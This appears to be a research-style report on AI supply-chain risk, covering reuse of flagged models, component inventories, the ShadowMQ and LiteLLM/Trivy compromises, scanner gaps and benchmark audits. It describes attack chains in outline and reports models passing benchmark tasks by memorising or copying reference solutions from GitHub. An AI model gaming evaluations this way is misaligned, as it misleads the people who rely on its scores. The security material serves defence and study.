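Developers also seem to revisit their choice of model less often than their choice of libraries. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. Developers changed the models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed libraries. They mostly added models and kept the old ones, so a flawed model may remain in a project long after its developers start using a newer one.

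External tools are another kind of dependency. Many AI applications connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a program called a server offers tools that a language model can use. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 such applications. About 85% listed their servers in a file, but the file had no standard name, so an automatic scanner could not rely on a filename to find it. Only 37% required a person's approval before a tool ran.

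### Four things that ordinary software has

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems lack four properties that make ordinary dependencies manageable.

*Verifiability* means that an outsider can check whether a component is what its maker claims. With ordinary software, the outsider can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare the copies bit by bit. Training the same model twice gives different weights, even on the same machines, so this comparison would also fail for a model nobody had tampered with. A *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can show that nobody has altered the model since its maker published the hash. But if an attacker tampered with the training, the published hash would match the corrupted model. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest repeating the steps that give the same result each time, such as preparing the data, and comparing the outputs,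 so that people need to trust only the training.

*Versioning* lets a company save a working combination of components and return to it later. Suppose a company has adjusted its filter to the way a particular hosted model refuses requests, but no dependency list records that the filter was adjusted for that model. If the provider replaces the model, the company has an untested combination and may be unable to get the old model back.

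*Observability* is the ability to notice a change in behavior and find its cause. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. Within two weeks, its operators rebuild the document index, tighten a filter and edit the model's instructions. The answers get worse, but response times and error rates look normal. Unless the system stores the versions of all its components with each answer, the operators can't easily tell which change to undo.

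*Traceability* means being able to list everything that went into a component and everything others have made from it. When researchers found child abuse images in the dataset LAION-5B in 2023, nobody could list all the models trained on it.

Cesarano and Monperrus identified these gaps by analyzing how AI systems work, and didn't measure how often each one causes harm. The gaps also aren't equally serious for everyone. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep the old version as long as it likes, but it still can't verify how the model was trained.

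### Where flagged models turn up

Nguyen and colleagues measured the reuse of models with suspected flaws. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026, and searched the code-hosting site GitHub for their exact names. They also used Hugging Face's records to find apps on the site that referred to the flagged models, and models that developers had fine-tuned from them. They found the names of 3,757 flagged models, or 22%, in GitHub code.

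The table shows the totals beside those for the text classifier mentioned earlier, which labels text as positive or negative and has more than 655,000 downloads.

| Where Nguyen and colleagues looked | All flagged models | The text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 5,040 repositories | 449 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages from 111 repositories | Packages from 5 repositories |
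| Fine-tuned models | 419 | 24 |
| Apps hosted on Hugging Face | 1,239 | 82 |

One of the 449 repositories belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. Its plug-in for Hugging Face refers to the classifier, and its developers publish *container images* (ready-to-run bundles of software) built from the same code. Some of the 82 hosted apps load the classifier directly, so any hidden code in the file could run on Hugging Face's servers. Users have downloaded the 24 fine-tuned models nearly 12,000 times. The database's warning is attached to the original model, and the people who maintain these other projects don't automatically receive it.

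Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,156 Python files, excluding test files, to find out how programs use a flagged model's name. They found four main patterns. In the simplest, the program passes the name directly to a function that downloads or loads the model. In the second, the program stores the name in a variable first. In the third, the name passes through a function that the developers wrote themselves, so a reader who sees only the loading step can't tell which model it loads. In the fourth, the program loads the model only under some condition, such as when there is no saved copy.

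None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's origin or a comparison with a known hash. The conditions in the last group served only practical purposes, such as avoiding a second download. This suggests that such checks are far from standard practice, though some programs may have had them. The search returned the most frequent structures, so it could have missed a precaution that only a few developers took, and it couldn't detect whether someone had inspected the model by hand.

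### From a reference to a risk

A model's name can appear in a repository without anyone running the model. The flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. Removing it would eliminate 976 of the 21,313 references, less than 5%. Counting only references in Python code outside test files makes much more difference, reducing the number of repositories from 5,040 to 817.

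The Activepieces plug-in is written in TypeScript, while pickle, the file format behind the warning about the classifier, is a Python format. The plug-in presumably sends requests to Hugging Face, which runs the model, and never opens the file itself. If so, someone who installs the Activepieces container would not run any code hidden in the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for places where a program loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the suspected flaw. They examined the uses of five common AI libraries in the non-test code and found 553 such places. In 272, the loading function had no setting to block hidden code. In another 261, developers had left out such a setting or turned it off. The remaining 20 involved flaws that take effect while the model is running.

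This is much better evidence of risk than the raw count of references, but some of these cases may be harmless. Leaving out a setting is dangerous only if the library's default is unsafe. PyTorch, one of the five libraries, made the safer setting its default in version 2.6, so the same line of code may be dangerous only on computers with an older version.

The model itself may also be harmless, because a flag comes from an automatic scan, not a demonstrated attack. Nguyen and colleagues didn't run the programs, which would have meant executing untrusted code on a large scale. They describe their results as potential exposure.

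Only 43 of the 419 fine-tuned models, about 10%, have flags of their own. The true share could be higher, since nobody had scanned most of the classifier's 24 descendants. But fine-tuning normally saves the new weights in a new file. This would not copy code hidden in the old file, though it could copy a malicious change to the model's architecture. The 419 models may therefore be better evidence that people have loaded flagged models than that they have created unsafe ones.

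The search also undercounts reuse, since it missed private code, models on other sites and names that a program assembles only when it runs. It is unclear whether the warnings discourage anyone, because Nguyen and colleagues give no comparable figure for models without flags, and some developers may have added a model before it was flagged. If 22% of similar unflagged models also appear on GitHub, the warnings have probably had little effect, whereas a figure of 60% could mean they had a large one.

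### What component inventories record

A *software bill of materials* is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a product. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its inventories for that component instead of asking every team whether they use it.

AI inventories list models and datasets as well as software packages. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes a widely used format that can record the models a model was derived from, its training data and its known ethical risks. In May 2026, the G7 (2026) issued its first guidance on the minimum contents of such an inventory. TechInformed reports that the guidance is voluntary and supplements the requirements for ordinary software inventories.

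Inventories of AI models often have fields that are empty or contain only placeholder text. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. Every inventory had the model's name and version, and 73% had a license. Only 39% included any information about datasets, and 10% had an assessment of safety risks. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

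None of the inventories included evaluation results. The tool is probably at fault, since many developers publish such results on their models' pages. It may also partly explain the other low figures, but a company relying on these inventories would lack the information whatever the cause.

Even a complete inventory would help with some flaws much more than others. If developers recorded every model's ancestors, anyone could find the classifier's 24 descendants in seconds. But recording that a guard model was trained on Aegis 2.0 would not show whether the guard's developers had counted "Needs Caution" examples as safe. An entry for gpt-oss-safeguard might not show which policy a company uses with it. If the guard is a hosted service, the provider may change it while the customer's inventory stays the same.

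Benchmarks fit even less well, because an inventory describes what a product contains and benchmarks are usually not part of the product. *AIBOM Fields Explained*, a guide from the software company Redwerk, does apply the dataset fields to evaluation data. One of these fields is a hash, which would change if someone corrected an answer key included in the dataset. The hash would stay the same if someone changed a test harness or grading code stored elsewhere, although either change could affect the score.

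Cesarano and Monperrus point out that inventories describe components one at a time and don't connect them across organizations. A company can use its own inventory to trace the components it depends on, but the maker of a faulty safety dataset has no list of the models that other people trained on it.

### No census of safety components

The studies above count packages, models and applications, but none reports how many products use a particular guard model, safety dataset, test harness or grader, and no other published study seems to either. Hu and colleagues sorted their packages into 14 categories, including gateways, training frameworks and plug-ins, but had no category for safety filters or evaluation. It is therefore unknown whether the most popular guard model protects 2% of AI products or 40%, or how many people a flaw in it would affect.

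Researchers could start by searching GitHub for the names of open guard models, as Nguyen and colleagues did for flagged ones. The result would have the same weaknesses, and it would miss most commercial products, whose code is private. Vendors of hosted filters have customer lists and could publish totals without naming customers. To count the use of benchmarks and graders, researchers would have to collect the reports that developers publish with new models and record the benchmarks, versions and graders used in each report.

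## Case reports of flaws that spread between AI projects

Case reports are needed to trace an actual flaw from one project to the next, because counts of dependent projects show only how far a flaw could spread. In a few cases, developers and security researchers have dated most of the steps from the original mistake to the repair. Two of these cases involve tools that developers were using to make their software safer.

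### ShadowMQ: one mistake in six serving frameworks

A large language model often runs on several machines, whose processes have to exchange messages. Many serving libraries use the ZeroMQ library for this. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and turns it back into a Python object using pickle, a format that can run code when a program loads it. This is safe if only trusted processes can send messages. But if the connection is open to a network and doesn't check who is sending, anyone who can reach it can run code on the server.

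Oligo Security found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and Meta fixed it that October. Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other serving frameworks. It named the pattern ShadowMQ and published its findings in November 2025. The table shows what each project had done by then.

| Project | Date of repair | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that can't carry code |
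| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a check that the sender has a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with another data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete | Made partial fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research framework | None | Left the flaw in place |

Oligo attributes the spread to copying. The evidence is good for SGLang, where the file lists vLLM as its source, and Oligo also reports that Modular borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence is weaker for the others. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes Meta's flaw as the root cause, but Oligo shows only that it found Meta's first, and identifies no file that vLLM or NVIDIA took from Meta. Their developers may have independently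 chosen the same convenient function, especially since, as Oligo points out, documentation rarely warns about it. If so, ShadowMQ resulted partly from copying and partly from separate teams making the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

Either way, Meta's repair did nothing for the other projects. The fixes in vLLM and TensorRT-LLM came seven months later, after Oligo had examined each project separately. vLLM's repair then didn't reach SGLang, even though SGLang's file named its source and its maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis. The form of the repair may have made this harder. vLLM's developers moved their users to a new engine, which was no help to a project that had copied only a file from the old one. (An operator who deliberately stayed on vLLM's old engine presumably kept the flaw too.)

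In November 2025, the unfixed flaws in SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had no published notices of their own, so a company running either framework would have received no automatic alert. It would have had to read Oligo's report to learn of the flaws.

It is unclear how much harm ShadowMQ did. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to AI servers in production. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, and Oligo did not say how many of these connections used pickle or report any attack that exploited the flaw. The severity of Meta's original flaw is also disputed, with published ratings of 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

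### How a security scanner let attackers into LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. A company can also run it as a gateway, a server that all of its requests to AI models pass through. The gateway usually holds the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. Users install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages.

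In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. They had gained access through Trivy, an open-source tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new version.

The attack on Trivy began in late February, when attackers exploited a configuration mistake in its automated build system and took a *token*, a password for programs, that gave them broad access, according to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, Trivy's maker. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days. During that time, the attackers could have used a token that still worked to read the new ones, according to *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of vulnerabilities.

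On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious release of Trivy. They also tampered with the plug-in that runs Trivy on GitHub, redirecting 76 of its 77 existing version names to malicious code. A project that had chosen a trusted version years earlier would run the malicious code without having updated anything. The code searched the machine for passwords and keys, sent them to the attackers and then ran the normal scan, so developers saw the results they expected.

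LiteLLM was one of the projects that ran Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives three reasons why this was enough to expose it. LiteLLM's build system didn't specify a version of Trivy, every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, even though the scanner didn't need them.

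The attackers uploaded the first malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and a second one 13 minutes later. The malicious code in the first version ran when someone used LiteLLM's gateway, while the code in the second ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing was using LiteLLM. Both versions collected keys for cloud services, databases and other systems. The malicious code was never in the public GitHub repository, so nobody could have found it by reading the source there.

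The flaw reached LiteLLM through Trivy, which ran during the build. Trivy left nothing of its own in the finished package, so even a complete inventory of LiteLLM's components would not have listed it. The flaw then spread to users who had LiteLLM as an ordinary dependency, often a transitive one, because frameworks for building AI agents load LiteLLM.

### Discovery by accident

The attackers' second version contained a programming mistake that made it start copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was testing a code editor plug-in that loaded LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM. Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, describes how McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to confirm that the code was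 malicious, and how Claude suggested reporting it to PyPI's security address. Trend Micro believes that without the mistake the theft could have continued for days or weeks.

PyPI's staff *quarantined* both versions, which stopped anyone from installing them, and later deleted them. Several projects that load LiteLLM, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI, proposed changes the same day to exclude the bad versions. LiteLLM's developers replaced their credentials, stopped publishing and brought in outside investigators. They also compared the published packages of older releases with their supposed source code, which can reveal an attack that the source code alone would not. On 30 March, they released a new version using a build system that kept its steps separate.

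Users who had installed either version had to replace every key on the affected machine, including keys unrelated to AI. Removing the package was not enough, because the attackers could keep using any stolen key until its owner replaced it.

### Forty minutes or five hours

Accounts of the attack differ on how long people could install the bad versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, a figure many later reports repeat, while Trend Micro gives about three hours. LiteLLM's notice advises users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, which may be the source of claims that the versions were available for five hours. PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00, but it had quarantined them well before then.

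The best figure for the time from upload to quarantine is 2 hours and 32 minutes, from PyPI, which ran the service and imposed the quarantine. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before any report.

The number of downloads also fits the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or about 780 a minute over 2 hours and 32 minutes. Over 40 minutes, the rate would be nearly 3,000 a minute, compared with the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute for all versions of LiteLLM combined. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave an earlier count of more than 40,000 downloads.

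PyPI estimated from the same rates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version and so took the newest. People who install it this way normally get fixes quickly, but here they got the malicious code just as quickly. People who used LiteLLM's official container image, which specified exact versions of its dependencies, were unaffected. PyPI now suggests that developers set their tools to ignore releases less than about three days old, with an exception for urgent security fixes. This delay would have blocked both malicious versions, but without the exception it would also have held back vLLM's fix for the XGrammar flaw.

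### How many organizations were affected

Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM has published how many victims there were. The number can't be inferred from the 119,000 downloads, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day.

Much larger claims appeared in August 2026, after security companies obtained files that the attackers had collected. Hudson Rock counted 433,909 files, linked some of them to 2,488 company domains, and attributed the thefts to LiteLLM. CloudSEK, which had a similar set of files, reported potential exposure at more than 2,500 organizations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) cautions that these totals are not a count of victims. The AI-generated summary in *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, omits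 this caution. It describes all 2,500 organizations as affected and wrongly describes the 434,000 files as software pipelines.

Most of the organizations were probably exposed through Trivy. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined the dates in 2,188 of the records and found that 2,085 of the organizations (95%) already appeared before 24 March, when the bad versions of LiteLLM came out. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers changed Trivy's version names. At most 103 organizations in this set could therefore have been exposed through LiteLLM alone, but the set may not include everyone affected, so the total could be higher.

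For at least one organization, the evidence goes beyond a matching file. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity service, linked the Trivy attack with high confidence to a break-in at a European Commission cloud account, from which the attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

Investigators attribute the attacks to a criminal group called TeamPCP. In *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, Otto (2026) reports that Australian police arrested two alleged members in August and that the group's attacks have compromised more than 1,000 organizations in total. By the time of the arrests, SOCRadar had seen someone offering the stolen data for sale.

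### A second attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM's developers strengthened their release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the changes included signing their container images, preventing anyone from changing what a version name referred to, and allowing only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish.

On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious version anyway. LiteLLM acknowledges that this time the project's own release system built, signed and published it. A user who checked the signature would have found it valid, because a signature proves only which system produced a file. The official container images, which had been safe in March, were also malicious.

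In LiteLLM's first account, the attackers used three engineers' GitHub accounts: one to change the release process, one to approve the release and one to delete the records. They had apparently found the engineers' tokens in the logs of LiteLLM's internal gateway, which was reachable from the internet. IT-Administrator adds that the team had temporarily given more people permission to publish that week, so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes to customers. LiteLLM later said parts of its first account were inaccurate or incomplete, so these details are less certain than the fact that its own system published the release.

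Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that about four and a half hours after the stolen data left the victims' systems, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud keys and checking whether they gave access to AI models.

All of these malicious releases were available for less than a day, as times from Aqua, PyPI and Help Net Security show:

| Malicious release | Month in 2026 | Time available |
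|---|---|---|
| Trivy's plug-in for GitHub | March | About 12 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | March | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, another Python package that the same attackers reached | March | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | October | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 as a container image | October | 2 hours 34 minutes |

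Flaws in copied code can last for years, as He and colleagues found, but these releases did their damage within hours because many machines install new versions automatically.

In December 2024, someone published two versions of the image-recognition library Ultralytics that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*. The developers removed them and released a clean version, but within days users reported two more malicious ones. The first repair had apparently left the attackers with a way back in, as Aqua's first replacement of credentials later did.

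### Ordinary mistakes in the same library

A shared gateway can also harm its users without an attacker. LiteLLM publishes reports on its own bugs, and several from 2026 describe ordinary code changes that caused problems for everyone who installed them.

LiteLLM lets a company add its own safety check on requests, called a guardrail, and logs what the check returns. Because of a bug in this logging, if the check returned the whole request, the log could include the user's secret keys in a form that anyone with access to the logs could read.

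Another bug, introduced by a change to LiteLLM in July, stopped some users of Anthropic's coding tool from getting the full discount that AI providers give on text they have recently processed. The share of text that qualified fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers were still correct, so the higher bills were the only sign of a fault. The developers fixed the bug after six days.

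On 3 September, developers put a fix for a memory bug into a test version of their software, but two days later they declared an older version stable without the fix. The bug began repeatedly crashing a customer's servers on 7 September, and the stable version got the fix on 9 September. An upstream patch gap can thus occur within a single project if its maintainers keep several versions going at once.

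### A gap in a model-file scanner

Trivy endangered its users because it had access to their secrets. A model-file scanner can endanger them simply by giving the wrong verdict.

Hugging Face scans uploaded models with Picklescan, an open-source tool that looks for hidden code in pickle files. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported that two models on the site contained malicious code that Picklescan had failed to flag. Hugging Face removed them within a day of hearing about them, and Picklescan's maintainers improved its handling of such files. Another security company, JFrog, then found three more flaws that could let a dangerous file pass as safe. JFrog told the maintainers in June 2025, they released a fix in September, and JFrog published its findings in December.

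This kind of flaw spreads in the same way as an error in a benchmark. The scanner is usually not part of the product that loads the model, so it won't appear in the product's list of dependencies. The product's developer sees only that the hosting site has raised no warning, and may not know which scanner or version the site used.

After the scanner is fixed, each site that uses it has to install the new version and rescan its existing files. Otherwise, a dangerous model that passed the old version will still look safe. People who have already downloaded the model will still have it, and the site may have no way to tell them. Developers can avoid much of the problem by choosing a file format that can't carry code, so they don't have to rely on the scanner to find it.

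### What gets into a case report

These reports are good evidence of how a flaw spreads and of the order of events, because readers can compare SGLang's file with vLLM's, or the time PyPI recorded an upload with the time of the first complaint. The timeline can still have gaps, as in October, when the attackers deleted some of LiteLLM's records.

Developers can't use these reports to estimate how likely such an attack is, because that would require knowing how many AI projects have similar weaknesses and how many of those were not attacked. The reports also contain little information about flaws that nobody has noticed. A programming mistake by the attackers exposed the LiteLLM attack in March, and more careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

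Many of the reports also come from companies with something to sell. Oligo follows its account of ShadowMQ by describing how its own product detects such attacks. SOCRadar blames LiteLLM in its title for exposing more than 2,500 companies, although its own analysis shows that nearly all of the organizations it examined were in the data before the bad versions existed. The makers of the affected software have an incentive to understate the harm, and LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes is the lowest anyone has given. PyPI's numbers are more trustworthy because PyPI had the records and sold neither LiteLLM nor a defense against the attack.

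The selection of cases is also uneven. Most became public because a server crashed, a key went missing or a security researcher was looking for vulnerabilities to publish. A wrong answer key or a mislabelled safety dataset would not come to light in these ways, so most of what is known about benchmark errors comes from people who checked the tasks and grading code one by one.

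## What audits of benchmarks and graders find

A benchmark task has at least four parts: an instruction, an environment to work in, a grader and a reference answer. The instruction may leave out something the grader requires, or the environment may lack a program that the instruction tells the model to use. The grader may reject good answers or accept bad ones, and the reference answer may be mistaken. Auditors have to examine all four parts together, because many faults are conflicts between them.

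### How an audit works

Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), the tool used in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, follows the usual steps. An AI agent downloads a benchmark and records where each task's instruction, environment, tests and reference answer are. A second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, reads these files and looks for faults. For each fault, it cites the file containing the evidence, explains why the fault matters and suggests a repair. It can also read recordings of models attempting the task, which may reveal problems that can't be seen in the files, such as an environment that has changed since the benchmark was released. People then check a sample of the findings.

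The agent rates a fault by imagining giving the instruction to five experienced developers. The fault is major if most of them could not reliably produce an answer that passes the tests, however much they knew. It is minor if a competent developer could work out what the tests require with some investigation. A task that is clear but difficult has no fault.

One task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, asks the model to run Windows 3.11 in an emulator and let other programs send it keystrokes. A model can do this in many ways, but the test tries only one connection, at a file path that the instruction never gives. In MMMU-Pro, which combines questions with images, one question shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* and asks what kind of building the artist made it for. The answer key gives a royal palace, but the painting is in a convent in Florence, so a model that correctly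 chooses "religious institution" loses the point. All three versions of the question have the same wrong key.

Auditing 500 tasks from their files alone costs about $200 to $400. Human review takes much longer. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task.

### Major faults in a quarter of tasks

ABA's developers ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks appear in AI companies' announcements of new models, and the rest come from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. ABA found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

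| Subject of the benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Search and retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

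Mathematics benchmarks probably do well because most answers are numbers that a program can check. Their faults are mostly in the instructions. In safety benchmarks, about half of the faults are in the grading. Replies to harmful requests can seldom be checked against a one-word answer, so these benchmarks often grade them with another model or a list of criteria, either of which can be unreliable.

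Seven of the 22 safety benchmarks account for about three quarters of the faulty tasks and raise the overall rate to 42.2%. In the other 15, about a fifth of tasks are faulty. ABA reported major faults in 115 of the 116 tasks in one benchmark and 197 of the 200 it checked in another. When ABA reports faults in nearly every task, the cause is probably something the tasks share, such as a grader, but ABA may also handle the benchmark's design badly.

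### How accurate the auditor is

The best test of ABA compares its findings with changes that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had proposed to 22 tasks without seeing ABA's results. Four of the changes were routine, such as giving a task more memory, and the rest addressed 21 distinct faults. ABA had found 14 of the 21 (a *recall* of 66.7%), or 17 if partial matches count.

By the same strict standard, 14 of ABA's 24 findings matched one of the fixes, which gives a *precision* (the share of findings that were correct) of 58.3%. This is a lower bound, because an unmatched finding may be a real fault that the maintainers missed. ABA also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had left alone. Its developers reviewed ABA's findings on seven of those tasks and judged eight of those 11 findings fully correct.

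In a separate check, reviewers fully agreed with 73% of 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks. If that rate held across all the benchmarks, the share of faulty tasks would fall from 25.7% to roughly 19%. But ABA also misses faults, so the true share could be higher than 25.7%. None of these checks included a safety benchmark, so the rate for safety benchmarks, the highest in the table, has the least support.

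When ABA's developers excluded tasks flagged for major or minor faults, the average score rose by nearly ten percentage points on both SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Terminal-Bench 2. Part of this rise is unsurprising, because removing any tasks that models usually fail raises the average, whether or not the tasks are faulty.

Changes in rank are more informative. The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their places, while one system lower down rose eight places and another fell eight. A small change in score could move a system that far because, after the exclusions, the systems from fourth to fifteenth place were within one point of each other. On Terminal-Bench 2, the system in second place fell to fifth and the one in seventh rose to second. When the developers excluded only major faults, the system originally in second place stayed there, so a company comparing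 products could get a different ranking depending on how strict an audit it used.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether models can solve real programming problems. Each task comes from a problem report in an open-source project. The model writes a fix, and the grader runs the project's own tests, which the model can't see. The first version, released in 2023, contained many unfair tasks, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024, it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies soon adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability.

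By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the fix. In 26, the tests checked for something that wasn't in the instructions, and the other seven had various faults.

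The tests for one task, from the code checker Pylint, load a function called `get_annotation`. The instruction never mentions this name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails. Another task comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs, and its tests check all three even though the instruction describes only one.

These 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly reported the share as 59.4% of the whole benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) wrongly described the faulty tests as ones that incorrect solutions could pass. OpenAI's main complaint was that the tests rejected correct solutions.

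The 16% is a minimum, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Because o3 usually passed those tasks, they probably have fewer overly strict tests. They could still have many overly lenient ones, since a lenient test would have helped o3 pass and kept the task out of the audit.

OpenAI also found that its own models and those of Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the reference fixes from memory. Faulty tests make this problem worse. One task requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A model that remembers the setting is much more likely to pass than an equally skilled model that doesn't.

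On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended and withdrawn

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) had described all of the new benchmark's tasks as human-verified. One day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks done with Claude's help. The audit found that many of the tests barely checked the requested feature, and that one task's tests required a wrong answer. The project that task came from had mistakenly made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". The project later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the tests written before the correction.

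In May, Datacurve compared SWE-Bench Pro with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It took 30 tasks from each and had an AI judge decide whether models' solutions worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. DeepSWE's rates were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve had a stake in this result, and 30 tasks is a small sample.

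In July, OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

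By then Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

Several groups have now audited the same 731 tasks, with very different totals:

| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | What it counted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
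| ABA, from files alone | Major faults | 85 |
| ABA, from files alone | Major or minor faults | 227 |
| OpenAI's agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 200 |
| OpenAI's engineers | Broken tasks | 249 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Tasks repaired or removed | 480 |

The last figure looks much worse than the others mainly because it includes more kinds of repair. For 247 of the 480 tasks, the main problem was in the grading setup or environment, and another 21 had no confirmed fault. That leaves 212 tasks, or 29%, with problems in the instructions or tests, close to OpenAI's estimate. However, the two audits used different categories and may have picked different tasks.

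### At least 105 passes on broken tasks

Before OpenAI's audit, the best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes (587 − 482) were on broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56.

A model can pass a broken task if lenient tests accept an incomplete solution, or if it guesses or remembers a requirement that the instruction omits. It may also find the answer online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access to GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

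Datacurve's figures also suggest that some of the passes didn't come from skill alone. If graders rejected 24% of correct solutions from every model, a model that solved every task would score only 76%, which is below the actual record. Datacurve's small sample may have been unrepresentative, or the best models may have been unusually good at meeting unstated requirements.

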